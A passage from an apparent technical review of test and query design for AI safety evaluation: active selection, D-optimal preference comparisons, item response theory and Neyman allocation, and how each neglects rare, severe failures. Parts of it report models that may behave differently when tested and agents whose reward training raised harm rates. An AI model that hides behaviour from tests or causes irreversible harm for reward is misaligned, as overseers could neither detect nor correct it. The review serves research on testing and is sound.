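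They also derive an upper bound on the total error. The bound grows with the largest ratio between how often an input arises in use and how often the design selects it, so an input that is common in use but rarely queried can allow a large error. Their new rule therefore multiplies information gain by two scores, one for how closely a query resembles the inputs in use and one for how well it counteracts the model's error. With suitable settings, the rule had the lowest error in all three simulated problems. In two of them, its queries resembled the inputs in use less than any rival rule's queries did, so representativeness cannot explain all of the improvement. With some other settings, the rule did worse than random selection.

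This approach protects the average prediction, to which a rare trigger contributes almost nothing, and a design that resembles traffic will rarely include one.

A model's errors can also influence which queries are selected. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026) found in *DIFFBED* that when a model is inaccurate for some designs, the search for informative queries exploits those inaccuracies. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (2026) shows that when the model is wrong, the designs ranked most informative can amplify bias and lead to confident, incorrect conclusions.

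The maximin design of Abdulsamad and colleagues guards against this kind of overconfidence. It chooses the experiment that would be most informative in the worst case, allowing the true joint distribution of parameters and results to differ from the assumed one by up to a set distance. In a simulated comparison of two product versions, where the results varied more than the model assumed, the typical error of the estimates fell from 0.106 to 0.071 at the best setting. The error also fell with randomly chosen designs, so part of the gain came from more cautious updating. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, modify information gain in a different way and also report greater robustness to outliers and wrong assumptions about noise.

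Maximin design would not find the unusual database name. The robust score can never exceed the ordinary information gain, so a triggered request with an information gain of 0.0005 bits under the single-rate model has a robust score of at most 0.0005 bits. The score also depends only on the statistical model's predictions for a request, which are the same with and without the trigger.

### A random share of the budget

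A defender of the standard rules can reply that nobody has to follow them for every query. A tester could draw a fixed share s of the n queries at random from traffic and let the rule choose the rest. If a trigger appears in a fraction q of traffic, the chance that at least one random query contains it is

1 − (1 − q)^(sn).

For a 95% chance, sn must be about 3/q. The table shows what a 10% share achieves.

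| How often the trigger arises | Chance of including it with a budget of 10,000 | Budget needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 300 million |

If the trigger causes a failure only some of the time, the chance of seeing a failure is lower still.

With this safeguard, the standard design keeps 90% of the budget, so the variance of its estimates rises by only 11% at most, and the typical error by about 5%, even if the random queries contribute nothing. The safeguard also limits the ratio in the bound from Tang and colleagues, because drawing 10% of the queries from traffic means that no input can be more than ten times as common in use as among the queries. It answers the third premise well for triggers that appear in at least one request in 1,000, if the budget runs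 to tens of thousands of queries, but only weakly for much rarer triggers.

Knowing where severe failures might occur helps far more than increasing the share of random queries. The unusual database name appears in one of every 10,000 privileged operations, but in only one of every 10 million requests. If the tester draws the random queries only from privileged operations, the trigger becomes 1,000 times more frequent, which moves it from the last row of the table to the row above. The tester can do this without knowing the trigger, as long as they know to sample privileged operations separately.

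Diverse queries can do even better if the similarity measure groups triggered requests together. Suppose the tester sorts privileged operations into 1,000 clusters and queries one from each. If all triggered requests fall in the same cluster and make up half of it, the tester has a 50% chance of querying one. If they are spread evenly over the clusters, the chance is 9.5%, the same as for 1,000 random draws.

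Mixing in random queries also makes it possible to correct for the bias that the selection rule introduces. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) corrects such bias by weighting the labeled examples. This weighting requires every relevant input to have some chance of being selected, and importance sampling places the same condition on its proposal distribution. A system that can recognize tests may also withhold a behavior in all of them, and reweighting those tests will not reveal it.

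## Choosing which comparisons people judge when training a model

When developers train a model on human preferences, each query asks a person to choose between two answers. If one answer is catastrophic and the other acceptable, nearly everyone makes the same choice, so the comparison provides little information under the usual formula. Yet a reward model that ranks such a pair wrongly could lead to great damage. Whether D-optimal selection skips these comparisons depends mainly on what the reward model already predicts about them.

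### The information in one comparison

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by removing its last layer. Each answer then becomes a list of features, φ, and its reward is the weighted sum θᵀφ. For the open model Gemma-7b-it, the list has 3,072 numbers. Let z be the features of answer A minus those of answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A is

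p = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀz)).

Only the difference in reward affects p, so adding 100 points to every answer would change nothing.

The log-odds of choosing A are θᵀz. Like a pass-or-fail test, one comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information about its log-odds. Because the log-odds change at the rate z as θ changes, the information about θ is

I = p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review of the field, that a good comparison has both a large difference in features and a result that is hard to predict. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the analogy of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

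If 99.9% of people would prefer the acceptable answer to the catastrophic one, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 when people are evenly split. With the same z, about 250 of these lopsided comparisons provide as much information as one evenly split comparison.

### A D-optimal selection loop

To calculate p, a selection rule needs θ, which is what the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore alternate between choosing pairs and fitting the model:

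1. Collect a small, varied set of labeled comparisons and fit θ.
2. Estimate p for every pair in the pool, and calculate how much each pair would raise the determinant of H, the total information so far.
3. Ask a person about the pair with the highest score, or about the top 50 or 100 to save computing time.
4. Refit θ, recalculate H, and repeat until the budget runs out.

An identity from linear algebra makes the second step fast:

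det(H + p(1 − p)zzᵀ) = det H × (1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z).

The term zᵀH⁻¹z is large when earlier comparisons give little information about the direction z. The rule can therefore still select a comparison with a predictable result if its direction is new.

Suppose comparisons that include the catastrophic answer are lopsided and involve a feature found in no others, while the other comparisons are even and all involve one ordinary feature. If each weight has a prior variance of 100, the first lopsided comparison raises the determinant by 10%, about as much as an eleventh even comparison would. With 1,000 comparisons to divide between the two kinds, the determinant is largest when 495 are lopsided.

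With a prior variance of 1, the first lopsided comparison raises the determinant by only 0.1%, and the best division of the 1,000 comparisons includes two lopsided ones. A preference of 99.9% corresponds to a reward gap of 6.9 points, which is almost impossible under this prior. The neglect comes from the combination of a lopsided result and a prior that makes large gaps very unlikely.

These figures assume the rule uses the true preference probability. In practice, a reward model that has not been trained on the new feature may estimate p at 0.5, which gives the pair the maximum factor of 0.25. The first comparison then multiplies the determinant by 26 with the wide prior and by 1.25 with the narrow one, so the rule may well select a few such pairs before the reward model learns to predict their outcomes.

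The greater danger is a reward model that is confidently wrong. If it has learned to favor polite, well-organized answers, it might estimate a 99.9% chance that people prefer a polite but catastrophic answer to the alternative. The rule would give this pair the same low score as one the model had judged correctly, and might never request the label that would correct the mistake. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, penalizes confident errors because they can mislead the selection of training data. It found that the model's size and starting point had the most effect on performance.

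The pool also has to contain a catastrophic answer before the rule can select it. In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts with ten answers each. If one answer in 10,000 were catastrophic, a round's pool would have a 39% chance of containing at least one.

### Learning how much worse an answer is

A single label usually shows that the catastrophic answer is worse, because 99.9% of people would say so, but it gives much less information about how much worse. With a prior variance of 100, the most probable reward gap is 3.4 points after one such label, 5.2 after ten unanimous labels and 7.2 after 100. If 99.9999% of people preferred the acceptable answer, the true gap would be 13.8 points, but the first 100 labels would almost certainly still be unanimous, so the estimates would be the same.

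The difference matters when a model must weigh a small benefit against a rare disaster. Suppose that skipping a safety check gains 0.01 points of reward but causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 times. With a gap of 6.9 points, the expected loss is 0.0069, so skipping the check looks worthwhile. With a gap of 13.8, the expected loss is 0.0138, which exceeds the gain, so the check is worth doing.

Estimating a gap of 6.9 to within about one point takes roughly 1,000 direct comparisons, and a gap of 13.8 takes about a million. Using answers of intermediate quality can reduce these numbers. If two such answers divide the 6.9-point gap into three equal steps, people prefer the better answer at each step about 91% of the time, and around 109 comparisons in total give the same precision as 1,000 direct ones. Dividing the 13.8-point gap into six equal steps reduces the number from about a million to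 about 440.

A D-optimal rule may favor these intermediate comparisons because their results are harder to predict. They may require comparing answers to different prompts, since a single prompt may not produce every level of severity. Shen and colleagues found that allowing comparisons between prompts usually made learning more efficient. But the advantage of intermediate comparisons depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If people's choices don't reflect severity in this additive way, the estimated gaps between levels will not add up to the true overall gap.

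The information gained from a comparison also depends on who judges it. In their work on dual selection, Liu and colleagues give each annotator a reliability β for each subject. This reliability multiplies the log-odds, so the information in a comparison becomes β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. They prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative.

For a gap of 6.9 points, the most informative annotator has a reliability of about 0.35 and picks the acceptable answer 92% of the time. An annotator with a reliability of 1 picks the acceptable answer 99.9% of the time, and each of their labels provides only a ninth as much information about the gap. Developers can estimate the size of the gap from occasional mistakes, provided their model of how people make mistakes is correct. They might still be reluctant to assign the most serious comparisons to the less reliable annotators.

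### What studies of active selection have measured

In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues proposed an early method for choosing preference queries by optimal design, with the allocation fixed in advance. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, they evaluated it with a ranking loss, which penalizes putting answers in the wrong order. Most later methods update their choices as labels arrive. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) combine D-optimal design with randomized exploration, in which the system tries behavior that would be best under randomly drawn reward weights.

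| Study | Data | Outcomes measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Two Anthropic datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness, with another reward model supplying the labels | Rank correlation over 500 answers per prompt, and the reward of the answer chosen from 500 | Two D-optimal rules did best of eight, across three language models |
| Liu and colleagues, dual selection | 42,306 human comparisons from the PRISM dataset | Share of pairs ranked correctly, and the average human score of the chosen answers | Average score of 69.7, against 68.7 for random selection |
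| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | A simulated cart balancing a pole, with artificial preferences | Reward achieved, and number of comparisons | Highest reward of three versions, with far fewer comparisons |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Share of pairs ranked correctly, and the average score of the answer chosen from eight | Beat five alternatives, with some small gains |

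These main results are averages that don't separate out rare, severe answers. If one test pair in 10,000 contained a catastrophic answer, a reward model could misjudge every such pair and still rank 99.99% of pairs correctly. The studies therefore can't show whether a selection rule neglects catastrophic answers.

Optimal design does not always improve even the average score. In the PRISM experiment, with 50 comparisons per batch, choosing both conversations and annotators at random gave an average score of 68.7. Choosing only the conversations by D-optimality gave 68.4, and choosing only the annotators that way gave 69.3. With 100 comparisons per batch, only dual selection, which chooses both by D-optimality, did better than random.

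One rule that Shen and colleagues tested avoids lopsided pairs by picking those with an estimated preference close to 50%, while another favors them by picking those with the largest estimated reward gap. Under the second rule, a pair with a catastrophic answer would rank near the top if the reward model recognized the catastrophe. D-optimality outperformed both rules, but the comparison measured how well the reward model ranked answers overall.

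Some methods leave out the factor p(1 − p). The designs of Mukherjee and colleagues and of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues depend only on the differences in features, so they do not penalize lopsided pairs. In the five-parameter simulation from the dual-selection study, leaving out the factor raised the average estimation error from 1.48 to 1.84, compared with 3.30 for random selection. Lopsidedness still affects such a method's guarantees. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total reward lost during learning, and this limit grows with the square root of the largest possible 1/(p(1 − p)). That square root is 2 if every comparison is even and about 32 if p reaches 99.9% for some.

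*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* goes further in the other direction. It aims to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in the pool, so it divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of the reward gap:

minimize over designs the largest value of √(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |θᵀz|.

Here M is the information per comparison under the design. A simpler version of the method subtracts the estimated gap from the uncertainty about the gap, then selects the pair with the largest result. Once a pair is clear-cut, the method stops querying it directly.

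A problem might have d separate features, with a reward gap of 1 for all but the last, whose gap is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on G-optimality needs d/ε² comparisons, while the simpler method needs d + 1/ε². With 20 features and ε = 0.1, these come to 2,000 and 120. The simpler method needs fewer because it stops querying the features with large gaps.

This objective penalizes designs that leave any pair's order uncertain, including the order of a catastrophic pair. But a reward model may order that pair correctly and still badly underestimate the gap between the two responses.

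A rule that selects only closely matched pairs can fail even at ranking the answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports a simulation with 60 pairs that had large reward gaps and 40 that had small ones. The rule that favored closely matched pairs concentrated on the 40, which all involved the same hidden direction. It left the preferred answer uncertain for many of the 60 easier pairs and did far worse than the other methods.

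### Averaging away a labeled harm

After training a reward model on good labels, developers adjust the language model to earn a high predicted reward, which can make it produce answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Liu and colleagues warn in their review that the reward model's errors can be largest on these answers. They add that most current methods optimize an average, although safety-critical uses may need stronger guarantees.

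*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on average reward dilutes the reward's existing penalty for a harm. Its benchmark, SafeTask, contains 1,295 tasks in which an AI agent uses business tools to carry out a harmless request. In about 12% of runs, a hidden hazard means that acting immediately is likely to cause irreversible damage. The agent can prevent the damage by checking first, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

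The standard training method in the experiment, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times. It then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The alternative, tail-aware post-training (TAP), maximizes

(1/β) log(average of e^(βr)), with β = −2.

Here r is the reward and β sets the aversion to risk. The exponential gives low rewards much more weight. For example, suppose acting immediately earns a reward of 1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the other 10%, while checking first always earns 0.7. Acting immediately has the higher average reward, 0.8 compared with 0.7. But it scores only 0.075 on the tail-aware objective, so checking is better by that measure.

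The table gives the percentage of hazardous SafeTask runs in which each agent caused harm.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with penalties eight times as large | Tail-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 56.9 |

Training on average reward made every model more harmful. Tail-aware training made every model less harmful, though all three still caused harm in most hazardous runs. On a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, the harm rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 31.2% to 86.3% under GRPO. It fell to zero under tail-aware training because the agent learned to ask permission in almost every run. The improvement was weakest for OLMo-3-7B on SafeTask, where instructing the untrained model to be careful gave a slightly lower harm rate (80.0%) than tail-aware training did.

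Averaging is only part of the reason larger penalties fail to protect against a rare disaster. In the example above, a plain average would favor checking if the disaster's reward were below −2 instead of −1. GRPO keeps a larger penalty from having this effect because it divides the rewards in each group by their spread. If one attempt out of eight ends in disaster, its standardized score levels off near −2.6 as the penalty grows.

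Tail-aware training also standardizes rewards, but before applying the exponential weights. When Dong and colleagues removed this step, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-4B ended up more harmful than before training. The safer agents did not become safer by refusing tasks. In five of the six model-benchmark combinations, their completion rate on tasks without a hazard was at most about five points below GRPO's.

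The experiments scored tasks automatically instead of using human comparisons, so the penalty for harm did not depend on estimating a reward gap from preferences. The hazards were also far more common than 1 in 10,000, and the researchers raised their frequency to 40% during training, then reweighted the results. At a natural rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight attempts would include a hazard, and reweighting the attempts within a group cannot help if none of them went wrong. For a hazard that rare, developers would first have to find it and make it common in the training tasks.

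## Choosing which tests to run on a trained model

Developers testing a trained model often want the same result from fewer runs. Item response theory selects the tests that best distinguish between models. Neyman allocation divides the runs among groups of tests to estimate the average failure rate as precisely as possible. Both rules give very few runs to situations that models nearly always handle well, so the argument that they neglect rare, high-stakes behaviors is stronger than the same argument against D-optimality. Neyman allocation is easy to fix because severity can be added directly to its formula, but adding severity to item response theory doesn't change which tests the rule picks.

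### Items that separate models

An *item* is one test prompt that a model passes or fails. In a safety benchmark, a pass is a safe answer. The two-parameter version of item response theory gives each AI model an ability θ, which here means its general tendency to answer safely. It gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a pass is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time, and the discrimination sets how steeply that probability rises with ability. The log-odds of a pass change by a for each unit of ability, so the information in one pass-or-fail result gains a factor of a²:

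I = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information peaks at a²/4, when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. If the discrimination a is 1, the peak is 0.25. An item with a difficulty 8 units below the model's ability has a pass probability of 99.97%, and its information is 0.00034, about 750 times less.

An adaptive test uses this formula as its query selection rule. It starts with a middling estimate of the model's ability, runs the most informative item for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. The next item is usually harder after a pass and easier after a failure. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the item parameters to the results of 102 language models, then used the method to track other models' capabilities during training. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, their method used a fiftieth as many items as random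 selection, yet its scores fluctuated less and better predicted results on a related benchmark.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applies the method to six safety benchmarks. It measures success by agreement, which is the rank correlation between the short test's results and the full benchmark's scores for ten models not used in the fitting. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach an agreement of 0.90, and the agreement reached with the same number of random items.

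| Benchmark | Items in full | Items needed | Agreement with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Where the adaptive test reached 0.90, it saved between 80% and 99.9% of the items, but not all of that saving came from the selection rule. On HarmBench, randomly chosen items did slightly better than the adaptive test. On SafetyBench, they reached 0.90 after about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

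*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* sets a stricter standard by requiring the selected items to recover both the full benchmark's score and the ranking. On three of its eight benchmarks, score estimates from ten adaptively selected items had 18–34% less error than those from ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight.

### What a short test leaves out

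A rank correlation of 0.90 across ten models is fairly loose agreement. If one model moved three places and the others kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.93. The correlation also doesn't reflect flaws that all the models share. If all ten deleted the wrong database in response to the same rare trigger, their ranking would be the same as if none did.

Using fewer test items reduces coverage. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 risk categories, so six prompts can cover at most six of them.

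Both studies also discard some items before selection begins. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removes items on which all models got the same result, because they can't distinguish the models. It also removes items with no usable answers, and the two groups together made up 188 of its 5,255 items. For its fixed short tests, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* drops items whose results have a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With 77 models, a single failure gives a variance of about 0.013, so this filter too removes only items on which all models got the same result.

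This is sensible for ranking existing models, but an item that 77 models have passed might still expose a severe failure in the next one. If the next model resembles a random draw from the same population, its probability of failing the item could be as high as about 4% under the 3/n rule.

Low discrimination is a less visible reason for dropping an item. The information formula includes the square of the discrimination parameter a, so an adaptive test avoids items on which strong and weak models do about equally well. Many of these items are faulty. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100-item MMLU tests contained an average of 0.01 mislabeled items under adaptive selection and 0.75 under random selection. However, an item that tests for a failure equally common in careful and careless models also has low discrimination, and the formula treats it the same way as a mislabeled item.

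The statistical model estimates failure rates on untested items by extrapolation. Suppose ten items match a trained model's ability exactly and each has a discrimination of 2. Together they provide 10 units of information, so the typical error in the ability estimate is 0.32. For an item with a discrimination of 1 that is 8 units easier, the fitted curve gives a failure rate of 1 in 3,000, accurate to within about a third, even though that item was never run. Measuring the rate directly with the same precision would take about 30,000 runs.

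As with explosives, the saving depends on the assumed curve. It also depends on knowing the item's difficulty, which can barely be estimated if no model has failed the item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that the estimated difficulty of an item that is far too easy drifts toward minus infinity, so the researchers use priors to keep the fit stable.

Severity weights don't help here because the statistical model has only one parameter, the AI model's ability. Whatever the severities are, total expected harm depends only on that ability, so the item that gives the most precise estimate of ability also gives the most precise estimate of harm.

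### Ranking models and certifying safety

Neither study presents a short test as proof that a model is safe. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends short tests for frequent checks during development. It warns that a short test predicts safety in real use no better than the full benchmark does, and that future models may need different items.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* acknowledges that scoring every answer as safe or unsafe discards information about severity. It also says that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in other text. The other study supports this concern. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across its eight benchmarks, while three factors, which the study named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm,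 explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked harmful.

Shorter tests can help developers search for severe failures by freeing up runs. A developer who ranked a model with six AIR-Bench prompts could use the other 5,688 runs to test privileged operations. The harm comes from treating results on six prompts as enough evidence to release the model.

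Item response theory can also flag surprising results with a *person-fit statistic*, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. Failing easy items while passing hard ones is improbable, even if the model's total score looks normal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the statistic by instructing models to be unusually cautious on some items, to imitate a model that changes its behavior during tests. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the statistic flagged at least 80% of these runs for every version of the instruction. But this check used 196 items, and an adaptive test that selects only items near the model's ability would leave out most of the easy items on which a failure would be surprising.

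The choice of rule also matters in ordinary product testing. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. The most accurate method tested modeled each version of the agent as having several abilities and chose questions by D-optimality. With 200 questions, its estimate of the pass rate on the full benchmark was off by an average of 1.03 percentage points.

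The team deployed a simpler method that sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into equal bands and runs one question from each. Any such subset includes some of the easiest questions, which an adaptive test would tend to skip.

Another of their methods, *caching*, skips questions whose results have been stable over the past week and reuses the old verdicts. It neglects these questions by design, so if one that has always passed starts to fail, the failure goes unnoticed. Even the strictest setting, which reused about 18% of the verdicts, misestimated the pass rate by an average of 0.81 points, or about four questions. She and Lin acknowledge that their accuracy measures don't directly show how often a method misses a regression or changes a release decision, and they recommend running the full benchmark periodically.

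### Neyman allocation

Neyman allocation starts from groups of tests, such as the ordinary, tool-using and privileged requests in the table of expected harm. Let W be a group's share of traffic, σ the standard deviation of its results (the square root of their variance) and n the number of tests it receives. The estimated average failure rate is the sum over groups of W times the observed failure rate. Its variance is the sum of

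W²σ²/n.

One more test in a group lowers this variance by W²σ²/(n(n + 1)). Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that putting each new test where the reduction is largest gives the best possible division at every budget. For large n, the reductions are equal across groups when Wσ/n is the same in each, so the best number of tests for group h out of a total of N is

n_h = N × W_hσ_h / (sum of Wσ over all groups).

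The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. For pass-or-fail results, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.218 for ordinary requests, 0.099 for tool-using ones and 0.010 for privileged operations. Multiplying each σ by its traffic share gives 0.196, 0.00985 and 0.00001. Privileged operations have the smallest product because they are uncommon and rarely fail.

To estimate expected harm instead of the failure rate, a tester can score each failure by its severity. This multiplies each group's σ by its severity, so the best way to divide the tests is in proportion to Wσ times severity. The table compares the results for 10,000 tests. The error figures round the half test under Neyman allocation up to one.

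| | Random sample of traffic | Neyman allocation | Severity-weighted Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 9,000 | 9,521 | 20 |
| Tool-using tests | 990 | 478 | 10 |
| Privileged tests | 10 | 0.5 | 9,970 |
| Typical error in average failure rate | 0.209 points | 0.206 points | 4.4 points |
| Typical error in harm per request | 32 | 100 | 1.0 |

Standard Neyman allocation gives privileged operations a twentieth of the tests they would get in a random sample, and reduces the error in the estimated average failure rate by only about 1.5%. This is the clearest case of neglect among the standard rules, and the neglect would remain even if the tester knew every failure rate exactly.

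I-optimality weighted by traffic would assign privileged operations about 13 tests, because the number of tests grows with the square root of W. Under Neyman allocation, which minimizes the variance of one overall average, the number grows with W itself. A group that makes up 0.1% of traffic can barely affect that average, so measuring it well does little to reduce the variance.

Severity weighting almost completely reverses the division of tests, but 9,970 privileged tests are still not many for a failure that happens once in 10,000. There is a 37% chance of seeing no privileged failure, in which case the estimated harm would be about 0.055 units per request instead of the true 1.055. Allocation alone can't solve this problem because, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't make failures more frequent within a group.

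However, the weighted design includes only 20 ordinary tests, so the typical error in its estimate of the average failure rate is nearly as large as the 4.6% rate itself. A developer who needs both figures has to compromise between the two designs.

The tester's guesses can be rough. Privileged operations would still get about 9,700 tests if the tester assumed they failed once in a million times instead of once in 10,000, or about 7,700 if the assumed severity were a hundred times too low. The serious mistake would be to assume a failure rate of exactly zero.

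### When the first sample contains no failures

Testers don't know each group's standard deviation in advance, so they usually estimate it from a small pilot and use the estimate in the formula. If a group has no failures in the pilot, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives it no further tests. Even a pilot of 1,000 privileged operations will probably contain no failures. Severity weights don't help in that case, because even a weight of 10 million multiplied by a standard deviation of zero is zero.

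Morikawa and colleagues measured the damage in simulations with five groups. The largest group had a 2% error rate and the smallest had 35%. If a pilot takes two cases from the largest group, the results match 96% of the time, which makes the group appear to have no variance. The table shows each rule's average squared error as a multiple of the error with known standard deviations, for budgets from 100 to 2,000 tests.

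| Rule | Multiple of the best achievable squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers in each group | 1.4–1.5 |
| One pilot, then a fixed division | 3.8–38 |
| Observed values, updated after each test | 4.7–79 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 |

Updating after each test doesn't solve the problem, because a group that gets no more tests produces no results to correct its estimate. Both rules that relied on observed values did worse than a rule that ignored the standard deviations.

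The proposed fix, TS-Neyman, treats each group's variance as uncertain. Before each test, it draws a plausible variance for every group from a posterior, calculates how much one more test in each group would help if the drawn values were correct, and tests the group with the largest gain. Choosing by random draws in this way is called Thompson sampling, which is the "TS" in the name. A group with few tests has a wide posterior, so it occasionally gets a high draw and another test.

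The posterior variance of a group with no observed failures never reaches zero. With one of the priors the researchers tried, it would average about 0.0005 after 1,000 privileged tests without a failure. The true variance is 0.0001, so the estimate would be cautiously high. Combined with severity weights, it would keep nearly all of the next tests on privileged operations.

TS-Neyman also did well on real data. The researchers grouped online comments by how confident a fixed classifier was about them, then estimated how often the classifier was wrong. With 2,000 labels, the best division gave 703 to the group where the classifier was least confident. TS-Neyman gave that group 695 on average, while the rule that updates observed values gave it 1,506. TS-Neyman's squared error was at most 8% above the best achievable, while the other rule's was more than 30 times the best with 2,000 labels.

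Without severity weights, however, TS-Neyman learns to neglect privileged operations more reliably. Morikawa and colleagues prove that its division of tests among groups converges to the Neyman allocation as the number of tests grows. In the example, that allocation would give privileged operations about one test in 20,600. The researchers warn that focusing on one average can give too few tests to groups that are "substantively important for fairness, safety, or policy reporting." They recommend setting a minimum number of tests for each group and reporting how many each received.

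A quota that reserves 1,000 of the 10,000 tests for privileged operations would raise the typical error in the estimated average failure rate by only about 5%, and it would cut the typical error in estimated harm per request from 100 units to about 3.

A similar problem arises when testers repeat the same tasks to average out a model's randomness. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Neyman allocation, which gives more runs to tasks with more variable results. The method estimates each task's variance partly from the results of other tasks, so the estimate stays above zero even if the model passes every pilot run, and every task gets at least one run after the pilot. Across 107 combinations of a model and a benchmark, the method reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% with eight runs per task and by 33.6% with 64. This reduction comes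 from repeating the most predictable tasks less often, and a task that a model fails once in 10,000 runs would be among the first to be repeated less.

### Active testing with a cheaper model

*Active testing* estimates a model's average score on a pool of test cases by labeling only a selected part of it. Instead of a pilot, a tester can use a cheaper *surrogate* model to predict which cases will have variable results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have the surrogate answer each question ten times. They put questions into five groups according to how much the answers differ in meaning, then assign labels in proportion to

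group size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75),

where p is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. The first term in the brackets imitates σ, and the constant 0.75 prevents a group's share from collapsing when the surrogate always gives the same answer.

The constant has a large effect. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the value in brackets always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. The method therefore samples every group at a rate at least 60% as high as any other group's. If the surrogate reproduced the true standard deviations in the running example, privileged operations would get about 8 of the 10,000 tests, which is far more than half a test but slightly fewer than the 10 in a random sample.

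With 70 labels, the method reduced the average squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform random sampling. It needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for equal precision. It did nearly as well as Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations. All four benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning or perception, with answers that a program could check, so the results don't show how the method handles rare harmful behavior.

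Earlier active testing methods select individual cases that are difficult for the surrogate, then correct for this by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be selected. When Liu and colleagues adapted this approach to written answers, it did no better than random sampling. The surrogate was sometimes confident on questions where the more capable model was uncertain. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so when one was, its large weight distorted the estimate. Random sampling within groups avoids these extreme weights and gives an unbiased estimate of the average even if the surrogate is wrong, but the sample can still contain no severe failures.

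### Failures hidden by a stable average

An accurate average can hide many prompts on which a model sometimes fails. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times on two small open models, then ran them another 150 times in a separate experiment.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
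| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

For Qwen, thirty times as many runs barely changed the estimated failure rate but doubled the number of prompts with an observed failure. A prompt that fails once in 50 runs on average has a 90% chance of passing five times in a row and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150. Such prompts add little to the overall rate, so a rule that aims only to estimate that rate would gain little by continuing after the first five runs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* would mostly miss these rare outputs, because it collected one answer per prompt with the models' randomness set to zero.

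Some of the extra failures may be scoring errors. On a sample of 200 answers, a human reader agreed with 81% of the automatic judge's failure labels, and over 150 runs the judge has many chances to make an occasional mistake. The comparison with Gemma suggests that such errors don't explain most of the Qwen result. Under the same judge, 16% of prompts with no failure in the first five runs failed later for Qwen, but only 3.8% did for Gemma.

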